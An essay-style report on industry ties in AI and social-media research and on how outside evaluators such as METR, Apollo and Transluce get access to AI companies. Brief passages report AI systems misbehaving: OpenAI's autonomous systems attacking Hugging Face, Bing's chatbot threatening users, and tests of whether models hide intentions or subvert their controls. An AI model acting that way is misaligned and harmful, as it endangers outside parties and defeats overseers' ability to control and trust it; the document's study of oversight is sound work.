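In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 social media papers in Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X within the period each journal sets for declaring interests. They found such ties for 49 per cent of the papers, but only 20 per cent mentioned one anywhere. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had a tie.

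This definition of a tie is broad. The most common kind was collaboration, and a paper could count because one author had recently written another paper with a Google employee, even if the company had paid nothing. But the search also missed many ties. When the team checked editors' CVs, it found that the public data included only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

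The ties were also concentrated in a small group. Only 21 per cent of the 1,210 authors had one, and a tenth of all authors accounted for 79 per cent of the support, measured in years. Almost everyone who had published six or more of these papers had a tie. A third of the papers with academic editors had an editor with a recent tie, and none of the published papers disclosed it. An independent researcher who wants to publish a critical study of Facebook in a leading journal may therefore need the approval of an editor with a tie to a social media company. That editor may judge the work fairly, but readers would not be told about the tie.

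No similar study seems to exist for AI, though one would be easier if more papers had disclosures like the one in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026). Its checklist covers money, donated computing, access to models, past jobs, shares and relatives who work for a company, whether or not the authors think they mattered. The team reported that a Swiss public grant had paid about $70 for API access, one of them worked for a bank, and they had no support from AI companies.

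### How academics adapt

*A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research* (Berman, Williams and Cohen, 2024) found that some academics had changed their research plans to match companies' interests. The study is based on interviews with 90 members of six university AI research networks in the United States, Britain and Australia, held between May 2022 and March 2023. One humanities scholar said that if they followed purely intellectual interests, "I'd look more like a traditional humanities scholar". Another described colleagues "rebranding themselves" as AI ethics researchers because that was where the money was.

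Others resisted, or at least appeared to go along while changing little. They described their existing projects in terms that companies would like, or argued for a wider definition of AI that would include their own work. Some were not worried about company influence but feared that exaggerated claims about AI would disappoint companies, which would then lose interest in funding them.

Governments and universities added to the pressure by rewarding research with practical impact, which often meant a partnership with a company, and a career could depend on arranging one. Academics without permanent jobs also expected to move between universities and industry, so they had reason to stay employable in both. Even if a university replaced every company grant with public money, its researchers might still seek company partners if the public funder asked for them.

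Berman and colleagues argue that academics had also absorbed companies' way of thinking. They point out that academics wanted their methods to work at scale and in many different settings. This is less convincing, since scientists usually want their results to apply widely, and a hospital might want a method that works for more than one disease. The interviews captured one period in each person's career, so they can't show where this ambition came from. Berman and colleagues also recruited some participants through referrals and did not report how many people held each view.

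The academics' adjustments matter for teaching even if each one is harmless. A doctoral student who joins one of these laboratories sees the adjusted research plan and may come to think of it as the normal way to study AI, even though the professor would have preferred a different plan.

### Different topics or different conclusions?

There is fairly good evidence that company ties are more common in research on some topics than on others. Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted the social media papers into five groups by the literature they cited. Company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, and unusually rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. Papers on the platforms received about twice as many citations each, so a lack of scientific interest does not explain why few of their authors had ties. Companies have an obvious reason to prefer research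 on their users' mistakes to research on their own design. But the team could not tell whether companies had changed researchers' interests or whether the pattern came from industrial selection.

In AI, Gnewuch and Ruas found only small differences in topic between company-funded papers and others. The ten most-cited fields received 77 per cent of the citations in company-funded papers, 75 per cent in those with other funding and 72 per cent in those with none, and the same broad fields dominated in all three groups. These fields are too broad to show the differences that matter most for independence, because a paper that makes a chatbot's safety training more efficient and one that shows how to break it could both be classed as artificial intelligence.

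Unlike the medical reviews, none of these studies tests whether company money changes conclusions. That would be hard to test with most AI papers, because they usually present a new method and report that it beats the old ones. A fair comparison would need many teams to study the same question, such as how often a particular chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, with some teams supported by the chatbot's maker and others not. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing researchers' papers from before and after they join a company, although some researchers may join because their interests have already shifted.

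There is some direct evidence of pressure inside companies. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone" in papers and to consult its policy and public relations staff on certain topics. Academics who write papers with company employees might well face the same review. This is a good reason to distinguish joint papers from research that a professor does alone with a company grant, though both might be listed as having industry ties.

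When the Campaign for Accountability, a non-profit, criticised Google's funding of academics, Google questioned its work because the group had received money from Oracle, a Google rival. The same suspicion of funders' interests is reasonable when scientists advise governments. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that one AI policy paper did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had company affiliations.

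### Research that would not otherwise exist

Defenders of company funding can accept most of these findings and still argue that the money does more good than harm, because it pays for research that nobody else would have funded. Some AI research needs data or computing power that universities rarely have. A company and a university worked together to develop RoBERTa, an influential language model from 2019. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) compares papers by company and university teams and argues that each contributes something different. Companies also fund some work on awkward subjects, such as a $20 million programme on fairness in AI that Amazon sponsored jointly with the US National Science Foundation.

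Whether a company grant adds research depends on what the recipient would have done without it. Suppose a professor has public money for two doctoral students, and a company pays for a third to make language models run faster. If the professor has time for all three, the grant adds a project without displacing another. But if she can supervise only two, the company's student may replace one who would have studied how chatbots treat benefit claimants. Her publication list would include a paper on faster models in both cases, so it wouldn't show whether the grant had displaced other research.

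Extra research can also skew a field's findings, as it did in the example of the hundred laboratories. Industry funded about a tenth of the AI papers at the leading conferences, far fewer than had public or non-profit support, so the effect on AI as a whole may be modest. The effect could be much larger in a small area, such as independent tests of one company's models, where a few grants might pay for most of the work.

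Bosten and Kleinberg cite research on Italian academics by Muscio and colleagues, who found that publications rose with company funding up to a certain level, after which the benefit vanished. The research measured how much academics published, not what they published about, so even the gains below that level could have come at the expense of other subjects.

A better test could compare applicants who narrowly won a company grant with those who narrowly lost, since the two groups should be similar in quality and interests. If the winners went on to publish more than the losers, and just as much work critical of the company, the grants would have added research. If they published about the same amount but less of it was critical, the grants would have displaced other work. Winners' names are often public, but the companies hold the scores and the list of people they turned down, so the study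 would need their cooperation.

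## Do universities act as an independent check on AI companies?

Academics have a good record of checking what outsiders can see of AI companies, such as how their products behave and how much they publish. They have done much less to check what happens inside the companies. A few small organisations and government institutes now do most of that work, and the companies must first agree to the terms.

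### Three audits

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, is the best-known academic audit of an AI product. They tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese service Face++ that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The usual test photographs showed mostly light-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru collected pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and sorted them by gender and skin tone. Microsoft's software misidentified the gender of 20.8 per cent of the darker-skinned women, and the other two misidentified more than 34 per cent. For lighter-skinned men, no company's error rate was above 0.8 per cent.

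Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies in the first audit had released new versions of their software, which cut the error rate for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's software, which the first audit had not covered, still misclassified about 31 per cent of these women, but Amazon disputed the result. The comparison suggests that the other companies acted because the first audit had named them, although their software might have improved anyway.

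Gebru was working for Microsoft's research division when *Gender Shades* appeared, and Microsoft's service performed best of the three it tested. Readers could fairly wonder whether her job had influenced the result, but anyone could check it by sending similar photographs to the same services.

In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and elsewhere score developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose, such as whether they explain where their training data came from. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from the December 2025 edition, gives OpenAI a zero on disclosing how it acquired the data for two of its models. OpenAI had listed public information from the internet and information from partners, users and its own trainers. It presumably scored zero because that list would fit almost any developer.

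The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, partly because companies gave the researchers information they had never published. In 2025 it fell to about 40. The researchers had changed some indicators and added companies, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the drop suggests that companies can stop answering once the embarrassment fades. Percy Liang, who directs CRFM, also co-founded Together AI, which rents out computing power and hosts open-weight models. His company benefits when developers release more, so he has a commercial as well as an academic interest in openness.

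In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of AI models. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh and colleagues found that the organisers had let a few large companies test many versions of a model privately and choose which score to publish. Meta tested 27 versions before it released its Llama 4 models.

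This practice inflates scores even if every version is equally good. If each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of ten points, the best of 27 identical versions will score about 20 points above its true level on average, while a company that submits one version gets no such advantage. Meta's versions were not identical, so some of its gain would have come legitimately from picking a better model. The organisers replied that their policy on unreleased models was already public, and they disputed several of the paper's figures.

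Several of the paper's main authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete in the same ranking, and their co-authors included academics from Stanford, Princeton and MIT. The Arena had begun as a research project at Berkeley and was becoming a company. A company therefore led the audit of a ranking that academics had built. Cohere had a good reason to examine closely how OpenAI, Google and Meta gained their advantage, which probably made the audit more thorough. It would have much less reason to investigate a practice that all the companies, including Cohere, shared.

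### Testing without permission

Buolamwini and Gebru did not need the companies' consent to test their systems on photographs of politicians. Someone who wants to test whether a chatbot will help with a cyberattack has less freedom. Cal State's contract forbids users to bypass safeguards, and other companies' standard terms have similar rules. A company can close the account of anyone who breaks them.

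*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith, provided the researchers report flaws responsibly. A company might reasonably worry that criminals would pose as researchers, so the proposal would let independent bodies, such as universities, vouch for genuine researchers. That would give universities a useful role even in tests they don't run. But the promises would be voluntary, so a company that disliked being tested could decline to make them.

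Legal protection also does not help outsiders answer questions that require more than API access. They would need the company's records to tell whether training rewarded a model for hiding its intentions, or whether the company's own monitoring missed something.

### How evaluators got inside

METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, has done the most work of this kind. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it asked people not to consider GPT-4 or Claude "audited", because its early tests of them had been informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements. It had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and it lacked the access for a proper evaluation. The terms of its testing have since improved, though unevenly.

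| Assessment | What the evaluators could examine | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's early tests of GPT-4 and Claude | Too little for a proper evaluation | METR had no right to disclose findings |
| METR on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model through an API, including its raw written reasoning and a "railfree" version | OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post |
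| METR on misalignment at Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither |
| METR on AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | A private risk report and extensive other internal data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and removed most of the best evidence |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | A handful of models, selected internal tests and their records | OpenAI can request redactions, and bars results on internal-only models |

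The October review shows what inside access can add. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

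After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A professor who had read only the public version could not have learned this. The reviewers, though, worked solely from a report that Anthropic had written, so they could judge its argument but not check whether its examples were typical.

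METR had far more information for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, but this time the public saw less of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, to say that Anthropic had redacted evidence and to list much of what it could not discuss.

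The evaluators know more than any outside academic, but academics cannot check the evaluators' reasoning the way they could repeat the *Gender Shades* study. METR also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second opinion would be useful.

METR has still published unwelcome conclusions. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR later updated its review, expecting changes to the report. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

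### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In October 2026, Anthropic gave a METR team what it called "employee-like access" to its systems. Sam Altman had promised in September that outside evaluators would get similar access at OpenAI, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first four "embedded assessors", its term for outsiders who work within the company. They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, none of which is a university.

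METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind so far and can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo will send six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them and whether anyone would notice. Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but also plans to publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work.

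*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI covers computing costs but pays Transluce no fee. It approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for further access. Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The full findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public will get no findings on internal-only models, where an outside warning may be most valuable because nobody else can test them. Transluce said the arrangement was "not comparable" to employee-level access.

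Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule keeps gossip out of the findings, but it may also discourage employees from reporting problems that the company is ignoring.

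Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety staff, so he had a grievance as well as direct knowledge. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Mowshowitz considered the programme good news, since nobody had forced OpenAI to do it, but still far short of the promise, which seems right.

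OpenAI is also helping to write the standards that it says are missing. It published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) in May and a set of principles in September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that one of these principles gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish. This delay is sensible, and common in computer security, when criminals could exploit a flaw, but it is harder to justify when assessors find that the company broke a promise.

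### Who pays the evaluators, and who trains them?

Evaluators have conflicts of interest too. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from those of OpenAI employees. The donations were unrestricted, and Transluce took no money from the companies themselves. Still, more than a third of its income came from people who worked for two companies it might assess. It will now assess OpenAI after receiving about five times as much from Anthropic's staff as from OpenAI's. METR has a stricter rule that bars donations from employees of the leading AI companies, but METR does accept model access and usage credits from the companies.

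The blogger SE Gyges thinks METR's rule does not go nearly far enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a shared centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that financial auditors would have to step aside in such circumstances. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands and can end the arrangement at any time. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a foundation that offers grants for university safety courses and whose main funders are investors in Anthropic.

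The points about staff numbers and revocable access are the strongest. Gyges does not identify any finding that METR softened, and several of METR's published reviews must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. But when a favourable conclusion rests on redacted evidence, readers have to trust the evaluator, so friendships and shared offices matter more than they would if readers could check the work.

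Universities remain involved through the people they train. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, co-founded Transluce with Sarah Schwettmann, a former MIT researcher. There seems to be no count of where evaluators' staff trained, but METR recruits from the same group of people as the AI companies do. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in a forum post that METR has to compete with the companies' offers because it needs to follow the latest safety research closely.

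Companies are now paying to train outside researchers as well. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026), OpenAI is giving outsiders stipends, model access and technical support for safety research from September 2026 to February 2027. Some of these fellows could become good evaluators, but they would begin their careers with OpenAI's money and models, much as Barak's students began with an OpenAI employee as their teacher.

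Universities may be able to contribute more through methods than through access. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, doubts that outsiders are ready to audit AI companies. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control, and that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to verify. If she is right, evaluators will learn little about that risk from six weeks inside OpenAI. Academics can develop such methods on open-weight models without a company's consent, and other laboratories can try to make the methods fail before an evaluator relies on them inside a company.

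### Government institutes

Government testers often depend on the same access, even though no company pays them and their staff do not need the industry's goodwill to keep their jobs. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had not been able to verify that the final version of the model's safeguards worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed an earlier problem and that its own testing confirmed this, so the public had only the company's word that the fix worked.

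Governments and nonprofits also rely on each other. METR works with AISI and gives technical help to the European Union's AI Office, so a weakness in METR's methods could affect several official bodies. A university group with different methods would be a useful safeguard even if it had less access, as long as someone in government read its work.

### When professors leave

In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied AI professors who left universities for industry between 2004 and 2018. After these professors left, students at their universities founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The effect was significant for tenured professors, professors at top universities and specialists in deep learning, the method behind today's language models. Of the several possibilities Gofman and Jin considered, the evidence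 best fitted the explanation that students had learned less about AI.

Founding a start-up is an odd measure of independence, since a student who never founds one might become an excellent government tester. But if the students did learn less, that would affect testers as much as founders. The study period ended four years before ChatGPT was released, and universities may find it easier to replace people now that more new AI PhDs are staying in academia. However, a new PhD does not immediately replace a tenured professor, and the study suggests that losing tenured professors does harm.

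A department has much the same loss if the professor joins an evaluator. Suppose the professor who teaches the hypothetical safety course moves to METR. Outside scrutiny of the companies would improve immediately, but if nobody took over the course, sixty students a year would miss it, or 600 over a decade. Even if only a few of those students would have become evaluators, the field could eventually have fewer evaluators than if the professor had stayed.

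### Advice from people with two employers

Governments can also weaken the check by taking advice without knowing who their advisers work for. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell named five contributors to the 2024 article *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* who had not disclosed company affiliations. The article argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that commit them heavily. One of the five was Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president of AI research. The other four, Fei-Fei Li, Gaël Varoquaux, Ion Stoica and Percy Liang, were founders of AI or data companies. Liang directs the Stanford centre behind the transparency index, and Stoica co-founded the company that now runs Chatbot Arena.

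Casper and colleagues object to the argument as well as the missing disclosure. They argue that companies hold much of the evidence about AI's harms, so a high standard of evidence favours them unless governments first require companies to disclose more. Their example is Microsoft, which never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. They therefore propose 15 regulatory goals aimed at producing evidence.

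This does not show that the five company ties shaped the article, and some of its content suggests they did not. It called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, although Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no particular role in these. Demanding a high standard of evidence is also a respectable position among academics with no company ties. Honest disclosure would have let legislators weigh the argument for themselves.

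In October 2024 the article gained a disclaimer that several authors had "unlisted affiliations" and were giving only their personal views. It did not name the authors or the companies, so a legislator would have had to look up all seventeen people to learn that one was a senior executive at Meta.

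## Which rules protect the independence of teachers and researchers, and do they work?

The mildest rule only requires experts to disclose who pays them. Stricter rules cap the time they can spend working for a company, limit what a company can demand in a contract with a university, or bar company staff from teaching. Medicine has used such rules for much longer than computer science, so most of the evidence comes from medicine.

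### Disclosure can make advice worse

A notice on a syllabus, like the one Barak put on his course website, should help students allow for bias in what they hear. This works only if they can estimate how much the professor's job has influenced the lectures and correct for it by about the right amount, and if the notice doesn't make the professor more biased.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can do that. According to Cain's dissertation, which has the same main title, the team had 147 students either guess the value of the coins in six jars or advise the guessers. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30, while guessers saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away. Guessers earned more for accurate guesses, as did some advisers. Other advisers earned more when the guess was too high, and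 only some of their guessers knew this.

| Advisers earned more when the guess was | Average advice | Average guess | Average error | Guesser's earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (disclosed) | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 | $1.64 |
| Too high (not disclosed) | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 | $1.59 |
| Too high (disclosed) | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 | $1.25 |

The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers who wanted high guesses gave higher advice, and disclosure raised their advice by another four dollars. Cain suggests that some advisers exaggerated because they expected guessers to discount the advice, while others felt free to exaggerate because the guessers had been warned. The warned guessers were almost exactly right on average, but their individual guesses varied so much that they made larger errors than guessers who weren't warned. They also earned less, though that difference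 narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052).

The jars were a flawed test because students tended to underestimate them, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. The team ran a second experiment with 261 people and four Pittsburgh houses, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each guesser kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers had to copy out the disclosure by hand. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested about $236,000 when the guesser didn't know this and $255,000 when the guesser did.

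Other researchers have found that disclosing conflicts of interest can reduce bias. Koch and Schmidt found this when advisers had reputations to protect and the people they advised got feedback, Church and Kuang when people could punish bad advice, and Sah when advisers had a professional duty to put clients first. Cain and Banker (2020), who review these experiments in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that the advisers often had to lie knowingly to mislead anyone, whereas real experts with a conflict usually believe what they say.

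Cain is defending his own result here, but the objection fits teaching well. A lecturer may sincerely tell students that her employer tests its models thoroughly enough, and no feedback at the end of the class will show whether she was right. The coin-jar experiment probably exaggerates the danger in another way, though, because its advisers' pay depended on each guess, while a professor with a company salary doesn't earn more for each student she convinces.

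Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that disclosing a conflict of interest can also make people feel pressure to follow advice, because rejecting it might look like distrust, and that the pressure eases when they can decline unobserved. A syllabus notice is therefore most useful before enrolment, when students can quietly choose another course, if there is one. Disclosure may also hurt honest advisers. *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) reports six experiments in which people were more eager to replace an adviser who disclosed a conflict, even when the advice was demonstrably good.

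### Open Payments

The United States has tried disclosure on a much larger scale in medicine. Since 2013, a federal law has required drug and device makers to report what they give doctors and teaching hospitals, and the government health agency CMS publishes the payments in a searchable database called Open Payments.

Company payments to healthcare providers rose from about $13.2 billion in 2024 to a record $14.67 billion in 2025, according to Healthcare Brew's *Pharma companies paid providers $14.7 billion in 2025. What does that mean?* About $9.5 billion of the 2025 total went to research, and $3.92 billion went to things like consulting, speeches and meals. Total payments might have grown faster without the public database. But in BMJ Group's *Most US neurologists prescribing MS drugs have received pharma industry cash* (2025), researchers said it was still unclear whether disclosure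 had reduced the effect of payments on prescribing.

Some states had their own disclosure laws before 2013. Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2025), in *From symbolism to substance*, credit the Massachusetts law with cutting four large drug companies' spending on doctors' travel by 44 per cent. The laws in Maine, Minnesota and West Virginia made little difference. Massachusetts named each recipient of $50 or more in a searchable database and could fine companies up to $5,000 for each violation, while the other three states enforced their laws weakly and published little.

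The 44 per cent is an indirect estimate. Cheng and colleagues compared Massachusetts with Maryland, which had no such law, and attributed the difference in the federal law's effect to what Massachusetts had already achieved. A comparison of two states over four years is weak evidence. Massachusetts also made companies adopt a code of conduct and audit themselves every year, so disclosure may not account for the whole effect.

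AI has nothing like Open Payments, so Abdalla and Abdalla had to search professors' CVs. Some universities have their own rules. Berkeley's computing and data science division requires people to disclose conflicts of interest, according to *Who's Shaping Tomorrow's AI Ethics?* (Viterbi Conversations in Ethics, 2025), but universities lack a standard way to review curriculum changes when a company is paying.

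### Limits on outside work

Universities commonly let professors work for companies but limit the time they spend on it. Harvard allows faculty to spend up to 20 per cent of their professional effort on outside work. Stanford allows 13 days of consulting a quarter, and the University of California generally allows 39 days in a nine-month academic year. All three limits come to about one day a week.

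The professor in the invented course works two days a week for an AI company, which would exceed all of these limits if she had an ordinary full-time contract. She would need a part-time post, a period of leave or an exemption, and the university could attach conditions to any of these.

These limits address conflicts of commitment by helping to ensure that professors do the job the university pays them for. But a professor could earn more from one day a week at an AI company than from the other four at the university, and a cap on days does not restrict what she teaches. A cap on outside pay or shares would address the conflict of interest more directly. No one seems to have measured whether the time limits affect teaching or research.

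### Contract terms

In 2014 the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) published *Recommended Principles to Guide Academy-Industry Relationships*, a book-length guide to dealing with companies. Its underlying principle is that academics should keep control of teaching and research, whoever pays for them. It covers freedom to publish, conflicts of interest among faculty and administrators, and grievance procedures. It also includes wording that universities can copy into faculty handbooks and union contracts. In 2025 the AAUP published a report on AI that called for faculty to have a real say in decisions about AI products. Both documents are recommendations and protect faculty only at universities that adopt them.

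A company should have no veto over what a course teaches or what its staff and students publish. The bank that paid for courses on Ayn Rand put its conditions in gift agreements. With AI, a veto is more likely to be in the product's terms of use, as with Cal State's ban on bypassing ChatGPT's safeguards. A co-teaching contract should therefore explicitly permit staff and students to test the company's product and publish the results. Publishing the contract takes little effort and lets faculty object to bad terms, as they did successfully at Western Carolina.

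Exit clauses need more care than they usually get. The bank's yearly instalments, for example, gave it lasting influence over the courses. A university is safer if it gets the money up front and has a right to leave. It also needs to know what it can keep after leaving. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that X, formerly Twitter, told some researchers to delete all the data they had collected from it or pay $42,000 a month. A course that builds its exercises on a company's data could lose them if the company made a similar demand.

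### Keeping company staff out

The strictest rules come from the Accreditation Council for Continuing Medical Education (ACCME), which oversees the courses that American doctors take after they qualify. Its *Standards for Integrity and Independence in Accredited Continuing Education* (2020) replaced rules that dated from 1992, and providers had to comply from January 2022. The standards don't apply to degree courses, even in medicine.

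Clause 3.2 is the most important. If a company's main business is making or selling healthcare products, its owners and employees can't plan or teach an accredited course, because ACCME considers their conflict impossible to resolve. There are three exceptions. Owners and employees can teach about something unrelated to the company's business, and they can teach basic science or research methods if they don't make recommendations about care. Technicians can show people how to use a medical device safely if they don't advise on whether to use it.

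Everyone else who controls the content must report all ties to such companies from the past 24 months, however small, including research grants that go to their university (3.1). The organiser must take steps against bias from any relevant tie (3.4) and tell learners about the tie before they start (3.5). Consultants count as having a tie but not as employees, so an employee who became a consultant could teach again once the organiser had taken those steps.

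Companies can still give money, but the organiser decides how to spend it, and the company can't pay the teachers or learners directly (4.1). Both sides sign an agreement before the course starts (4.2), and learners are told who the donor is but don't see its logo (4.4). Marketing isn't allowed in the teaching room for 30 minutes before and after a live session (5.2).

Company support for these courses fell steeply after 2007. The figures for 2007 and 2010 come from American Medical News (2011), those for 2012 from MM+M's *CME income up, despite pharma cuts*, and the rest from ACCME (2026).

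| Year | Company support | Share of course providers' income |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | $1.2 billion | 47% |
| 2010 | $830 million | 37% |
| 2012 | $662 million | about 29% |
| 2015 | $694 million | 28% |
| 2021 | $895 million | 32% |
| 2025 | $842 million | 22% |

The rules may not have caused the fall. Kopelow (2009), then ACCME's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that the company share had been declining since 2003, a year before ACCME updated its standards. The steepest drop also coincided with the financial crisis. The latest standards don't seem to have deterred companies, whose support fell by only 6 per cent between 2021 and 2025.

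Some of the money may have moved from direct support to advertising and exhibitions, which brought in $847 million in 2025, slightly more than direct support. The two totalled about $1.7 billion. That is more than the 2007 peak of $1.5 billion reported in *Commercial funding of accredited continuing medical education*, although it is worth less after inflation. Their combined share of income has still fallen, from 62 per cent in 2004 to 44 per cent.

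None of this shows whether the courses became less biased. Companies now support only 7 per cent of activities, but those account for 22 per cent of doctors' attendances. In 2025, problems with teachers' ties to industry were the most common reason ACCME put providers on probation or asked them for progress reports. ACCME is evidently checking, but providers still find these rules hard to follow.

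### The medical rules in an AI course

Suppose the professor's company also gives each student in the hypothetical course $100 of credits, sends a guest speaker and holds a recruiting event after the last class. The definitions in the medical rules would have to change before the rules could cover this company, because ACCME lists software developers among the organisations it can accredit. A version for computing could apply to companies whose main business is making or selling AI models.

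| Clause | What would change | What students would lose |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2, the professor | She could teach how models work and how to test them, but someone else would run the final month on the safety of commercial models | Her knowledge of how a company decides to release a model |
| 3.2, the guest | An engineer could show students how to use the API, but not argue that the model is safe enough | A chance to question the company in class |
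| 3.1 and 3.5 | Teaching assistants would declare internships and grants from the past two years | Nothing |
| 4.1, 4.2 and 4.4 | The department would hand out the credits under a signed agreement | Nothing, unless the donor withdrew |
| 2.3 | The company could not get students' names from the university without their consent | Some convenience in setting up accounts |
| 5.2 | Recruiters would wait half an hour, and slides would carry no logos | Nothing |

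A department could adopt most of these changes next term. Clause 3.2 would be harder to adopt. Its exceptions apply to a whole activity, so the university would have to split the course in two and find another teacher for the second part. If nobody else in the department could teach it, the students would lose the month that matters most for the independent check.

The clause would also exclude many professors who aren't on a company's payroll. Founders count as owners, so someone like Percy Liang, who co-founded Together AI, couldn't teach subjects related to its business. But a professor with shares in a listed company such as Microsoft would only have to declare them.

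The company's guest could still speak at an optional evening event clearly labelled as separate from the course. Students would hear the same talk, and those who disagreed with it wouldn't have to say so in front of the person who grades them.

### Measures in the classroom

If a department can't replace the professor, a colleague with no company ties could choose the readings for the final month and grade the projects that test the company's model. That would take a few days' work, and students could publish results unfavorable to the model without wondering how this would affect their marks.

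Assigned critics, as in Princeton's debates, make disagreement part of the coursework. This helps because people may hesitate to reject advice after the adviser discloses a conflict of interest. Speakers from rival companies also help, but where the companies agree, the course needs someone from a regulator, a consumer group or a trade union. Staff could make debate easier by recording a guest's lecture but not the discussion, and by letting the guest leave before the end.

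The order of events may also matter. In Cain's experiments, guessers received the advice before they saw the jar or read about the house, and people's guesses tend to drift towards a number they have just seen. In another of his studies, 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a figure that was far too high or too low. Warning them that someone had chosen the figure to mislead them made no significant difference. An AI course could have students test a model and write down their conclusions before they hear the company's account of its safety.

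These measures are cheap, but nobody seems to have tested whether any of them makes students of company-taught courses more critical.

### Reforms for technology research

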